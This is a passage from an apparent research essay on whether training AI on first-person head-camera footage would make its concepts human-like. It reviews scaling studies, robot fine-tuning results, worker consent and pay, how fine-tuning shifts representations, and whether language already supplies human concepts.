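Dong and colleagues tested directly what more footage teaches a world model. They trained Cosmos 3, NVIDIA's pretrained video model, on subsets of 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 hours of the Mecka footage. Each subset contained all the smaller ones and kept roughly the same mix of places. Given one frame, a description of the activity and a record of how the wearer's head, arms and hands will move, the model has to generate the frames that follow.

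The test used 150 clips from a separate recording campaign, with different people, sites and cameras. More than a third of the kinds of place in it never appeared in training. The model predicted 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds. The researchers outlined the hands and the handled objects in both the real and the generated video and measured how well the outlines overlapped:

overlap = area inside both outlines / area inside either outline

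Suppose a mug covers 100 pixels in the real frame and 100 in the generated one, and the two outlines share 70. The overlap score is the 70 shared pixels divided by the 130 that the mug covers in at least one frame, or 0.54. The program that traces the outlines makes mistakes, so a perfect prediction would score about 0.93 for hands and 0.90 for objects.

Scores for hands and objects both rose with more footage, but hand scores began to level off, gaining 0.12 between 300 and 3,000 hours and only 0.06 between 3,000 and 30,000. Object scores started lower and were still rising steadily at 30,000 hours, so it is unclear where they would level off.

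To find out, the researchers made the hands easy. They drew the wearer's hands and arms as a coloured skeleton in the right place in each frame and gave that to the model too. With 300 hours and the skeleton, the model drew hands as well as it had with about 15,000 hours and no skeleton. Since the hands were now nearly as good as they would get, the researchers could see how the objects improved on their own account. They fitted both sets of scores with a curve that levels off:

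S = S∞ − c / D^α

D is the number of hours, S is the score, S∞ is the limit the score approaches, and the constants c and α describe how fast it approaches that limit.

| With the skeleton | Hands | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from 300 to 30,000 hours | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Estimated limit (S∞) | 0.800 | 0.565 |
| Limit as a share of the highest measurable score | 86% | 63% |

At 30,000 hours the object score was 0.527. If the curve is right, more footage of the same kind could raise it to at most 0.565, a gain of 0.038. Making the model four times as large raised the limit for objects by 0.034 but barely changed the limit for hands. At that rate, it would take about six more fourfold increases, or about 4,000 times as many parameters, for objects to reach the level of hands.

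#### Changing the objective

Cosmos 3 learns by predicting how to remove noise mixed into future frames. When the noise is moderate, the frames still show roughly where a spoon ends up, so the network can restore them without inferring what the hand did to the spoon. Dong and colleagues therefore added extra noise wherever something was moving near the hands, and also counted errors there more heavily.

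The new objective raised the object score from 0.527 to 0.546 with 30,000 hours of footage, and from 0.513 to 0.532 with 10,000 hours. It therefore did at least as well with 10,000 hours as the old objective did with 30,000. Adding noise in random places, or weighting the errors more heavily without adding noise, produced almost none of the gain. But the improvement was about the same at every amount of footage, and the object scores remained far below the hand scores.

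#### How far to trust the limit

The smaller subsets also had fewer training steps, so the study can't separate the effect of more footage from that of longer training. The researchers think that, if anything, this makes their limits too high, because longer training would have helped the small subsets most. All the training footage came from one supplier, and the limit depends on the curve holding beyond 30,000 hours. The results apply only to models that generate pixels. A JEPA might learn more about objects from the same video, but this test can't measure that, because a JEPA produces no picture in which to outline them.

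A more basic reservation is that the study shows what extra first-person footage adds to a model that had already learned from other data. The proposal concerns what a network learns first, and a network that saw head-camera video from the start could behave differently.

### Cause and effect

The gap between the model's hand and object scores matters because most cause and effect in this footage consists of hands acting on objects. A person's concept of cutting bread includes the loaf coming apart. The model received the hand movements as input, so its good hand scores mainly show that it can draw hands in the positions it was given. Only the object scores test whether it has learned what an action does.

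Some of its failures would look strange to anyone. A rigid board stretches, and a spoon stays on the table after the hand has picked it up. A cucumber vanishes when the hand moves away, which is an error about object permanence.

A model can score low on a concept it has. Nobody could predict from a single frame exactly how a sheet of paper will crumple, since that depends on its stiffness and on forces the camera can't record. A model that predicts a fold in a slightly different place loses points, though it may have a sound concept of folding. Dong and colleagues didn't give the task to people, so their study measures the model's capability but not how close its concept of folding is to ours. Researchers could ask people to choose between several generated endings, or to say which ones are impossible, and then check whether the model assigns a low probability to the endings people rejected.

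In first-person video, the hand usually covers the part of the object it is acting on just as contact happens. Shao reports that developers ask Memories.ai for wrist-camera footage to see exactly when a hand touches something. The wearer's own view may therefore be one of the worse ones for learning concepts such as gripping or opening, since the wearer feels contact that the video doesn't show.

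### Why robots keep improving

The robotics companies' findings sound quite different. They report that more human video keeps producing better robots. *EgoScale* (2026), the research behind GR00T N1.7, found that a robot model's prediction error on held-out data fell by about the same amount with each doubling of the hours of human video. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, adds that task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000, and lists how far the trend extends as an open question. For GR00T 2, using all of the human video instead of none raised performance on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%, according to the Russian report.

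Dyna Robotics goes further and claims that performance improves with every added hour "without hitting plateaus". In the newsletter *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, topicqueue checked that claim against the company's technical report. The often-repeated rise from 20% to between 80% and 90% came from a single manufacturing task, and the average over 14 tasks reached at most 53%. Dyna ran and scored its own tests and has released neither the model nor the data.

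These results are compatible with those of Dong and colleagues. A robot's success rate combines everything that makes it better at a task, including better hand movements and further training on the robot itself. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned their model on a simulated humanoid robot, the human footage raised the score for hands by 0.07 and for objects by 0.03. Their skeleton and changed objective then added another 0.17 and 0.06. A robot that folds shirts more reliably after 20,000 hours of video may have learned very little more about cloth. Even if it has learned more, its success rate doesn't show whether it groups cloths and garments as people do.

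The idea that more first-person footage isn't always better is old in robotics. Dasari and colleagues (2023), in *An Unbiased Look at Datasets for Visuo-Motor Pre-Training*, found that ordinary image collections such as ImageNet were surprisingly competitive for training robots, and that the kind of images in a dataset mattered more than the number. The collections were tiny by present standards, so the result is now mainly of historical interest, but today's buyers are also learning that variety matters.

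### Whose experience it is

Most of the people in these videos are at work, and most are doing something with their hands. Egocentric-100K was filmed entirely in factories, and Labellerr reports that the 14,228 workers in it are in Southeast Asia. The Mecka footage is much more varied. It covers 116 kinds of place, including homes, bakeries, flower shops and farms, and none makes up more than 8.3% of the clips. The most common tasks are still packaging, cleaning, making things, folding clothes and shaping dough. In Humaid's *EgoViz-120* (2026), a small public dataset, mopping floors takes up 47% of the hours.

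An hour of repeated work also adds less than an hour of varied work. Michael Cho, whose company Frodobots makes cameras for this kind of recording, told The Business Times that after a few days on an assembly line there may be little left to learn. Li Zhongyu, a robotics researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told 易 that a video repeated a hundred thousand times may add up to a hundred thousand hours but contains hardly any more information.

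Conversation and leisure are almost absent. Egocentric-100K has no sound. Arian Sadeghi of Micro1 told Yang, "We haven't even gotten to human interactions", and estimated that robots would need billions of hours. Two smaller research collections fill some of the gap, though neither is a record of people talking over dinner or watching their children play. *Xperience-10M* has 10,000 hours with sound, and *IndEgo* (Chavan, Imgrund and colleagues, 2025) has about 197 hours of industrial work, focusing on pairs of people working together.

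The instructions to the wearers also change the footage. MyRobin tells workers to keep their hands and the objects in frame, avoid faces and switch the camera off during breaks. Someone following these rules holds their head differently from someone who has forgotten about the camera. The case for first-person video depends on the camera recording roughly what people choose to look at, but here the customer has made that choice.

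Rajalingam gave Yang an example of what this leaves out. A robot tidying a playroom has to tell a doll from a baby, or it might put the baby in a bin. The proposal is meant to teach AI this kind of distinction, but footage that avoids faces will contain many objects and very few babies.

Where the video is filmed also matters. Rajalingam pointed out that brooms and kitchens in India are very different from those in the United States. American wages can be three times as high as those in India or Vietnam, but some of his customers pay more for footage of American homes because they expect to sell their first robots there. Much of the cheap footage comes from India and Southeast Asia, and a network trained on it might learn a human concept of a broom that differs from the one its eventual owners have. Micro1's recordings from 71 countries would help if a buyer mixed them evenly.

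### Consent and replacement

易 describes a seamstress whose factory gave its workers head cameras and offered an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing them. Nearly everyone accepted. 易 writes that many gave little thought to where the videos would go or how they would be used. Agreeing to wear a camera on those terms falls well short of agreeing to train a machine that may later do the same work. It is also hard to refuse an employer who supplies the camera.

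The companies say the money is easy to earn. Siddharth Kumar, who runs MyRobin, told The Business Times that a worker who records five or six hours a day can add up to 3.3 million rupiah (about US$187) a month to a normal salary. That is more than half of Jakarta's minimum wage, and he says the worker does nothing extra for it. It works out to about US$1.50 an hour over 22 working days a month. People who film at home for the Chinese platform 觅蜂派 may earn less. It pays a basic 20 yuan for each approved hour, plus bonuses for long days, but renting the camera costs 19 to 39 yuan a day. Without a bonus, the first hour or two of pay each day only covers the camera rental.

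Kumar said workers had not raised the fear of replacement with him directly, though he assumed some had asked about it. He expects robots to take over some tasks and new jobs supervising them to appear, but did not say what those jobs would be. In *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs*, Hadid and Khandekar (2026) report for NPR on Indian factory workers whose employers ask them to wear cameras, and describe the ultimate goal as training robots to take over. A safety project that bought the same footage to improve a system's concepts would still add to demand for it.

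Bystanders are not paid and usually have no say in being recorded. Shao notes that the recordings can capture co-workers and passers-by. A corpus that more closely resembles ordinary life will record more people who never agreed to take part. Humaid says that its camera operators agreed to both the recording and its public release, and it uses software to blur the face of anyone who appears. The blurring protects people reasonably well but, as in Ego4D, it hides their expressions.

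### Can a safety project get the footage it needs?

It is possible to get enough first-person video for pretraining. The first 200,000 hours are free, and a million hours would probably cost between a few million dollars and a few tens of millions. If the experiments on children's footage are a guide, a group could begin testing the proposal with a few hundred hours.

Most of the footage on sale, though, doesn't suit the full proposal, because it shows little of a person's day beyond manual tasks. It should be good for teaching concepts of tools, containers, food and everyday manual actions, which are among the concepts most open to influence if convergence is only partial. But the study by Dong and colleagues suggests that buying more of it would not teach a model much more about what actions do to objects.

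Better footage need not cost much more in wages. If 100 people recorded 12 hours a day for a year, they would produce 100 × 12 × 365 = 438,000 hours. At Yang's wages of US$5 to US$20 an hour, this would cost US$2.2 million to US$8.8 million, though people would surely want more per hour to record their whole day than to record chores such as ironing. The project would also need lighter cameras with longer battery life, and the agreement of all 100 people's families, friends and colleagues. That agreement would be much harder to get than the money, and robot companies have little reason to seek it.

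## Whether the effect survives later training

An encoder pretrained on head-camera footage would be trained further before use, on web images, captions, instructions and perhaps a robot's own movements, and each stage would change it. The fourth premise is that any human-like categories it learned from the footage survive this later training.

Task performance, the representation, and the representation's likeness to human concepts can each persist through later training without the others. Rotating the representation, for instance, would change every list of numbers in it but no odd-one-out answer. A system can also lose a skill while its representation stays the same. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) studies forgetting, the loss of something learned earlier, mainly in systems with a frozen pretrained network and one trainable layer on top. Because the pretrained network is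 frozen, any forgetting in such a system happens in the trainable layer, which takes the representation as input.

### How fine-tuning moves a representation

The blade encoder from earlier represents a kitchen knife as (5, 0), a box cutter as (4, 3) and a stapler as (0, 5). Suppose a company adds a linear layer that at first passes these lists through unchanged, and then trains that layer for a robot that tidies offices. The training uses only staplers. The robot's score for "belongs in the desk drawer" is the second number, which is 5 for a stapler, and the company wants it to be 10. One step of training changes the representation of an item x by:

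change = η × e × (x · s) × v

Here s is the stapler's original list, and x · s measures how much the item overlaps with it. The error e is 10 − 5 = 5, v is the direction used to compute the score, (0, 1), and η is the step size, for example 0.04. The overlap is 25 for the stapler, 15 for the box cutter and 0 for the knife, so their second numbers rise by 5, 3 and 0.

| Object | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
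| Kitchen knife | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Box cutter | (4, 3) | (4, 6) |
| Stapler | (0, 5) | (0, 10) |

The similarity between the knife and the box cutter falls from 0.8 to 0.55, while the similarity between the box cutter and the stapler rises from 0.6 to 0.83. The odd one out is now the knife instead of the stapler, although the training included neither knives nor box cutters. The usual checks would miss this change, because the robot gets its score right and the earlier linear probe for blades still classifies all three objects correctly.

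Kumar and colleagues (2022) described this kind of uneven change in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Fine-tuning changes the features of data like the training examples more than those of other data, which distorts the relations between them. When the test data differed greatly from the training data, fine-tuning could do worse than freezing the network and training only a linear layer on top. They addressed this by training that top layer first and then the whole network. In the stapler example, changing v to (0, 2) would by itself bring the score to 10. The error would then be zero, so training the whole network afterwards would leave the representation unchanged.

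The problem persists in vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in pictures and an instruction and output a robot's movements. Engineers usually build them by fine-tuning a vision-language model on robot data. Kachaev (2025), in *Don't Blind Your VLA*, probed such models and found that straightforward fine-tuning on actions degrades their visual representations. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) reports that a model trained only to copy demonstrations lost 94% of its accuracy at answering questions about photos within 10,000 training steps. Some of that loss may come from a reduced ability to answer questions rather than from damage to the model's underlying groupings.

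Other evidence is more encouraging. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports the finding in its title and cites earlier work in which pretraining reduced forgetting without eliminating it. This finding may be compatible with the less encouraging evidence, because a robot could remember how to do its earlier tasks after losing much of its general knowledge of pictures. That general knowledge matters more for the proposal.

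### What lasts after robot training

*HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing whether an effect survives later training, but only an effect on capability. The researchers trained copies of Wan2.2, a published video generator, on 100 to 5,000 hours of first-person video, with the camera wearers' hand movements converted into approximate robot actions. They trained other copies on up to 5,000 hours of data from robots that people steered remotely. Every copy then received the same further training on 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks. The researchers measured each copy's error in predicting robot movements on new examples of those tasks and on 25 tasks left out of the further training.

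| Pretraining before the robot stage | Error on the 15 tasks | Error on the 25 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First-person video, 100 hours | 0.0080 | 0.0234 |
| First-person video, 5,000 hours | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
| Robot data, 5,000 hours | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |

On the 15 practised tasks, pretraining on 5,000 hours of first-person video gave an error close to that from the same amount of robot data. On the 25 other tasks, the error with video was about 20% lower. The wording of the paper's abstract suggests that video also gave a 24% lower loss than robot data, but in the results section that figure is relative to plain Wan2.2, which had neither kind of extra pretraining.

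The same caution applies to the success rates on a physical robot. The first-person model succeeded in 92.5% of trials with familiar objects and 90.0% with new ones, compared with 40.0% and 0% for plain Wan2.2, which had no extra pretraining. Ma and colleagues report no physical trials of the copies pretrained on robot data.

The advantage lasted for as long as it was measured. On one task, sorting fruit and vegetables, the first-person model's error stayed below that of plain Wan2.2 throughout the robot training stage and ended about 2.4 times lower. But this may be because the first-person video was more varied, rather than because of its viewpoint. In the 100-hour sets, it contained about 45,000 separate recorded movements, compared with about 8,000 in the robot data.

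In a second study, *Open-HumanWAM*, largely the same group (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) pretrained models on up to 50,000 hours of first-person video, again starting from a version of Wan2.2. They then trained each model on 50 simulated robot tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task, all against a plain background. In the version that generates a short future video before choosing its actions, success against that background was about 88% with or without first-person pretraining. With new backgrounds and table surfaces, it was 29.2% without first-person pretraining, 49.1% after 100 hours and 73.2% after 50,000 hours. Physical trials followed the same pattern. Under changed lighting and tablecloths, first-person pretraining raised average success on four tasks from 2.5% to 67.5%, though with only ten trials per task.

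This is roughly what the stapler example would lead us to expect. The robot demonstrations determine how the model handles the scenes they cover, while the earlier training still affects how it handles other scenes. If first-person categories survive at all, they may likewise survive for images that later training didn't cover, in which case unusual images would be a better test than ordinary ones.

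In the main experiments, the model had to predict the wearer's hand movements as well as the video. When the researchers removed that target and pretrained on 1,000 hours of video alone, the success rate with new backgrounds stayed near 13% however long the pretraining ran. With hand movements included, it rose from 30.0% to 40.4% over the same period. Wan2.2 could already predict video, so it may have learned little from more practice at it. Still, most of the lasting benefit came from records of action, which plain footage lacks, and this somewhat weakens the case for the proposal.

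The other result shows that a later training stage can easily reduce the gain. In a version that chooses its actions without using future frames, adding two wrist cameras during robot training cut success with new backgrounds from 46.1% to about 33%. Success in the plain scene fell by only about one percentage point, so testing only on familiar scenes would have revealed little of the loss.

#### Human video at the last stage

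Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, added human video much later in training. They fine-tuned π0.5, a VLA already trained on many robots, on equal parts robot data and first-person human video. The robot data showed eggs going into cartons, and five hours of human video showed people sorting them by colour. Without the human video, the robot placed eggs more or less at random and got 57% of them right, compared with 78% when the video was included.

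The human video helped only if the model had first learned from a wide enough range of robot scenes and tasks. With little or no robot pretraining, the video had no effect or made the model worse. As the robot pretraining became more varied, the model's representations of human and robot footage began to overlap.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found smaller gains in *EgoStudy*. They kept the robot data fixed and increased the first-person data a hundredfold, to about 1,850 hours. After further robot training, success rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for a VLA and from 39.6% to 45.4% for a world-action model, which predicts future video along with the robot's actions. Each success rate comes from 240 trials, so chance could explain either gain. The VLA's representations of human and robot footage moved closer together, while the world-action model's showed no consistent change. Yuan and colleagues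 suggest that a model that must generate future video has to keep track of whether it is showing a hand or a gripper.

All four studies show, with varying strength, that a capability gained from first-person video can remain after robot training or when the two are combined. None of them measures conceptual alignment. Even the measure of overlap between human and robot footage only compares two kinds of input to the same network and uses no human judgements.

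### The order in which engineers build current systems

The proposal is usually to start training with first-person video, but in these recipes the network trains on it after learning from general video, or from captioned images and text.

| Study | Starting network | Place of first-person video | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HumanScale* | Wan2.2, a video generator | After general video | Robot data |
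| *Open-HumanWAM* | Wan2.2 | After general video | Robot data, in some versions after wrist-camera footage |
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen3-VL or Wan2.1 | After general pretraining, mixed with robot data | More robot data |
| Kareer and colleagues | π0.5 | Last, mixed with robot data | Nothing |

The world models in the 30,000-hour study have a similar history. Dong and colleagues write that two of their three Cosmos 3 models, Nano and Super, have networks adapted from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. These networks had already been trained on text containing human categories before they were trained on the Mecka footage. Edge, the smallest model, has a video-generating network trained from scratch, but it had also finished general pretraining before the Mecka footage was introduced.

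It isn't clear whether first-person video would have more influence at the start of training or at the end. In the stapler example, training changes the encoder in proportion to its error, so data it already handles well barely changes it. A network trained on web data first would therefore keep most of its web categories through a late first-person stage, and would change mainly where it still makes mistakes, perhaps on half-hidden or upside-down mugs. But little training would follow to undo those changes. A network trained on first-person video from the start would build its first categories from it, but those categories would have to survive all the later training. A million hours of web video, for example, would be 200 times as much as 5,000 hours of head-camera footage.

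The case for putting the footage first is therefore strongest if early training leaves a mark that later training can't easily remove.

### Critical periods

Some experiments suggest that the effect survives later training. A critical period is a phase early in training with an outsized effect on a network's final performance. According to *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025), many training techniques bring little or no benefit after this phase. The paper offers a method for finding when the phase ends, so that engineers can stop using those techniques then and save compute.

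*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the best-known experiment. The researchers trained an image classifier on deliberately flawed data, then on clean data for 160 passes through the full set. The longer the classifier trained on flawed data, the lower its accuracy tended to be after those 160 passes. Starting with only 1,000 images did more damage than starting with flawed data. If networks trained on head-camera video behave the same way, starting with footage from only a few kitchens could do lasting harm.

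*IDSISA* (2026), a paper on making networks forget chosen training data, draws on this literature to argue that a network largely settles early which features it will rely on, and that further training mostly sharpens them. It also lists conditions that would weaken this argument. The early phase may last longer in some architectures or tasks, some learning-rate schedules delay it, and features of rare classes may separate later than those of common ones. The last condition matters for head-camera footage, which shows many hands and worktops but very few babies, so the features that tell a baby from a doll might form only after the first-person stage had ended.

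These findings fall well short of establishing the fourth premise. The replication shows that a bad start can permanently lower accuracy, but not that categories learned early survive later training. Small classifiers are also trained on the same images many times, whereas 10,000 training steps in the 50,000-hour run of *Open-HumanWAM* covered only about 2% of the footage. Other results suggest that early training does not fix a network's features. Kachaev found that fine-tuning on robot data badly degraded them, and five hours of video at the last stage taught a robot to sort eggs. On present evidence, starting with first-person video may have some lasting effect, but that effect has no special protection from later training.

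### Ways to keep the effect

Engineers could protect first-person categories by freezing the encoder, so that its odd-one-out answers never change. But freezing reduces performance. In simulated robot tasks, *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* reports 43.1% success with the pretrained model frozen and 61.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing also protects only the encoder. Later layers can still rescale its outputs, as the added layer did with the stapler, and the robot acts on what those layers compute.

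One compromise is to freeze only part of the model during later training. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) keeps part of the visual encoder fixed. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) protects the early layers while the model learns about actions, then lets the whole model change for the final task. However, early layers mostly handle simple visual features, so a grouping such as "blades" might well be in the layers that can still change.

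Another method is to keep mixing first-person video into every later training stage. *TFGN* (2026) cites a recommendation that old data make up 25% to 50% of the mix when a language model continues its pretraining. If the amount of new data stays the same, making old data a share r of the mix multiplies total training by 1 / (1 − r), which is 1.33 at 25% and 2 at 50%. For a large model, doubling a training stage could cost far more than the footage did.

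The result also depends on what the network has to predict from the mixed-in video. In *EGOWAM*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained robot models on human and robot data together. When the models learned only to copy movements, adding human data often made the robot perform worse. The human data helped when the models also had to predict the coming scene, and it helped much more when they predicted DINO features or the motion of points in space than when they predicted pixels. A project that mixed in footage with a poorly chosen prediction target could do the extra training and keep little of the effect.

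Penalising drift is cheaper in data. The engineer keeps a frozen copy of the original network and adds a term to the loss that grows as the new representations move away from the old:

loss = task error + λ × drift

A larger λ preserves more of what the network learned in pretraining but lets it learn less of the new task. In the stapler example, suppose the task error is (10 − score)² and the drift is the squared change in the stapler's second number, with v fixed. When λ is 1, training settles on a score of 7.5. The box cutter moves to (4, 4.5), and the knife still becomes the odd one out. When λ is 4, the box cutter moves only to (4, 3.6) and the stapler remains the odd one out, but the score reaches only 6 instead of the desired 10.

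Real networks have more capacity, so they can learn a new task while losing less of what they learned before. A method called Anchor-Align penalizes a model for moving away from its old representations and also trains it to match movements with words. In simulated robot tests, the model kept about 65% of its accuracy on questions about photos and succeeded at 71.9% of its tasks, a higher rate than with ordinary fine-tuning. Some of that gain comes from matching movements with words. The engineer also has to run the old network alongside the new one on every image the penalty covers. If those images came only from the robot's own task, the penalty would not directly protect categories that the task doesn't involve.

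*Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) comes closest to the proposal. During fine-tuning, its method ties a robot model's internal representations of actions to those of EgoHOD, a frozen model trained on first-person video of hands and objects, so the footage can influence a network that never trained on it. But the method can pass on only what EgoHOD has learned, so someone would first have to show that EgoHOD groups actions as people do.

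The remaining option is to leave later training unconstrained and realign the network with human judgements at the end. This would require a set of such judgements and another round of fine-tuning, which carries its own risk of distortion. If it worked well enough, there would be little reason to start with first-person video.

### Tracking odd-one-out answers through training

To test the fourth premise directly, researchers could train two copies of one network on the same task, one with first-person video and the other with the same number of hours of web video. They would then put both copies through identical later stages, such as training on captioned images and then on robot demonstrations. At regular checkpoints, they would give both copies the odd-one-out task and record how often each copy's choices match people's.

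The quantity to watch is the gap between the copies, because later training might make both more human-like:

share retained = gap at the checkpoint / gap at the start

Suppose the first-person copy's agreement with people rises from 48% to 51% during later training, while the web copy's rises from 44% to 50%. The first-person copy has become more like people, but its advantage over the web copy has shrunk from four points to one.

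Measuring a gap that small takes more than the 500 triplets in Athreya and Malladi's test. With 40,000, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.7 percentage points, and researchers could easily draw that many from the millions of existing THINGS choices. Repeating the training from several random starts, to check that the gap isn't an accident of one run, would take more resources. At each checkpoint, the researchers should also record task performance and the CKA between the network and its own starting point. They could then tell whether a representation had stayed the same or had changed while remaining equally human-like. A second pair of copies, with the first-person stage moved to the end, would show which order gives the footage more influence.

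Like the matched-camera experiment, this one should test awkward views and categories based on bodies and tasks as well as THINGS. Web images and robot demonstrations might narrow the gap least in those added tests.

Part of this can be done without new training. The *Open-HumanWAM* project has released its networks from before and after robot training, and Wan2.2, their starting point, is also public. Running all three on the odd-one-out task would show whether the video generator moved towards human groupings after 50,000 hours of first-person video, and whether it moved back after robot training. There is no matched copy trained on web video, so a rise in agreement with human groupings could come from extra training of any kind. A fall after robot training would still be informative, particularly if the robot's success rate rose at the same time.

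## Whether language or human judgements already do the job

The fifth premise is that nothing cheaper than first-person video would make a model's concepts human-like. Text is the obvious alternative, since current models have already learned from vast amounts of it. The argument for text is that people reveal their concepts through how they use words. Someone who calls a box cutter a knife, for example, shows something about what their concept of a knife includes. Models learn how people use words from text and image captions, so their concepts should already be tied to ours, and first-person video should add little.

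In the essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo mentions a strong form of this view, that anyone who learns a language thereby learns its ontology (the kinds of thing its speakers take to exist). Del Rivo thinks the view is partly correct, and expects that a system that has learned to pick out dogs and chairs will probably keep the human concepts as it improves, because there may be no better guide to what counts as a dog than the features people use. But Del Rivo expects alien concepts in physics and mathematics, and in specialised fields where people invent concepts for a purpose, as they did with the pawn in chess. This counts against the video proposal, because a head camera records plenty of dogs and chairs but little that would help with the concepts most likely to become alien.

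The argument from language is weakest where it assumes that a model that uses a word correctly will also sort what it sees by that concept. A language model may correctly explain why a box cutter is dangerous while the image encoder attached to it groups box cutters with staplers. This grouping need not matter if the encoder's output still lets the language model identify the box cutter, because the language model can then supply the fact that it is sharp. But if the box cutter is half hidden under a tea towel and the encoder represents it just as it would a pen, what the language model learned from text won't help.

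### What captions do to an image encoder

CLIP uses the contrastive loss described earlier, but each positive pair is a picture and its caption instead of two views of one picture. Training therefore favours information that the picture and caption share. This helps with things that rarely appear close together in time, such as the kitchen knife and the workshop chisel. People describe both as "sharp", and if the text encoder represents the two captions similarly, training makes the representations of the two pictures more similar too.

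The same process neglects whatever people don't bother to write. Few captions mention that a mug is close enough to grab or that its handle points away from the camera.

Muttenthaler and colleagues found that image-text models agreed with people's odd-one-out choices substantially more often than models trained on ImageNet alone. Making the ImageNet models bigger did not reliably increase agreement. Across all the models, accuracy on ImageNet was almost unrelated to agreement with people (a correlation of 0.10). Among the image-text models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy agreed with people less.

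Captions may not be the only reason that models trained on them do better. Models trained on labelled image collections larger and more varied than ImageNet also did substantially better, and caption collections tend to be large and varied too. But labels are a form of language, since "knife" is in effect a one-word caption. DINOv2, which learned from a large image collection without labels or captions, scored 43% on the recent THINGS test, against 50% for CLIP. This suggests that words add something, though the two models also learned from different pictures.

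*EgoBabyVLM* ran a cleaner test by keeping the pictures the same and changing only which captions went with them. It trained a CLIP-like model on captioned photos, then repeated the training with some or all of the captions randomly reassigned. The model's score at matching words and sentences with pictures fell from 66.5% with the right captions to 61.2% with three quarters of them reassigned, and to 48.8%, about chance, with all of them reassigned. The overall trend was the same on an older set of tests that also measures how closely a model's answers resemble people's.

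The image encoder hardly changed, scoring about 66% on object recognition even when every caption was wrong. It was trained on the pictures before captions were added, and that training continued alongside the captions, which probably protected it. These scores measure capability, so the encoder's groupings could still have become more or less human. Testing the encoders trained on correct and reassigned captions on the odd-one-out task would separate the effect of words from the effect of pictures better than any comparison of CLIP with DINOv2.

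### Smell, touch and movement

Text may teach some parts of a concept better than others. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words that people had already rated on 18 scales. Seven scales were general, such as how exciting a word is or how easily it calls up an image. Six measured how strongly people experience the thing through a sense such as smell, and five covered movements of a body part such as the torso.

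Four models rated the same words under the same instructions. The table shows the number of scales with no evidence that a model agreed less with individual people than people agreed with each other.

| Model | Trained on | General (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

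In total, the models matched people in 16 of 28 comparisons on general scales, 4 of 24 on sensory scales and 2 of 20 on motor scales. All six sensory and motor matches came from GPT-4. Gemini was also trained on images but had none, so training on images can't fully explain GPT-4's matches.

In a separate analysis that shows more clearly what images contribute, models with visual training agreed better with people on scales related to vision and touch. Seeing rough and soft surfaces may teach a model something about how they feel. Xu and colleagues did not test video, but if this is right, video of any kind could improve more than a model's visual concepts. First-person video also shows hands at work, which might help with movement, where the models did worst.

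Language can carry some sensory knowledge without images. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no sight represent colours much as sighted people do. But people born with little or no sight have also touched things all their lives, so they are an imperfect comparison for a model that has learned only from text.

All four models are now old, and newer ones match people more closely. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, taste, movement, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89, and larger models did better.

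The models did much worse on another test by Chlapanis and colleagues. For each of 293 abstract nouns, a model listed four properties or situations associated with it. The researchers classified the answers as relating to the senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social life, or verbal associations. They checked whether the models used each category for the same words as people did. The best correlation between models and people was about 0.37, compared with about 0.97 between groups of people. In a second experiment with different words, the figures were 0.33 and 0.91.

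The models listed more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. For "art", a person may think of awe or a favourite concert, whereas a model is more likely to produce a related word. A model can therefore give a human-like answer when someone asks how emotional a concept is, yet leave emotion out when nobody asks. This matters for oversight because an overseer's question may draw out knowledge that the system doesn't use when making its own plans.

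These results also count against the broader hope that scale alone will lead vision and language models to represent the world as people do, since they all have to model the same world. The image models that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested did not become reliably more human with size, and neither did the language models when they listed properties freely. In that task, three leading models from different companies resembled each other much more than they resembled people. Models may therefore converge on concepts that differ from ours. However, the task used abstract nouns, which are a hard case, and the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict more agreement on concrete objects such as mugs and chairs.

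### Words and head-camera footage together

Children see things and hear words for them at the same time. In a 2024 study, Vong, Lake and colleagues trained a network on a small sample of one child's experience, 61 hours of head-camera video with transcripts of the speech. Given a word such as "ball" and four frames from the child's videos, the network chose the right frame 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

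To test whether that child was a special case, Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, trained separate models on data from each of the three children in SAYCam, using automatic transcripts. On 41 common categories, the best models for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The lowest score was for a child whose parents often talked to each other about things that were not in view.

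These models are unusually relevant to the proposal because they learned visual categories before names. The image encoder first learned from one child's footage without any words. The researchers then froze nearly all of the encoder and trained the language part and a thin connecting layer to match frames with speech. The models could still attach many common names to the categories they had already learned. On the original test, a model trained on all the footage from the first child reached 63.2%, while CLIP, which was trained with web captions, reached only 66.7%.

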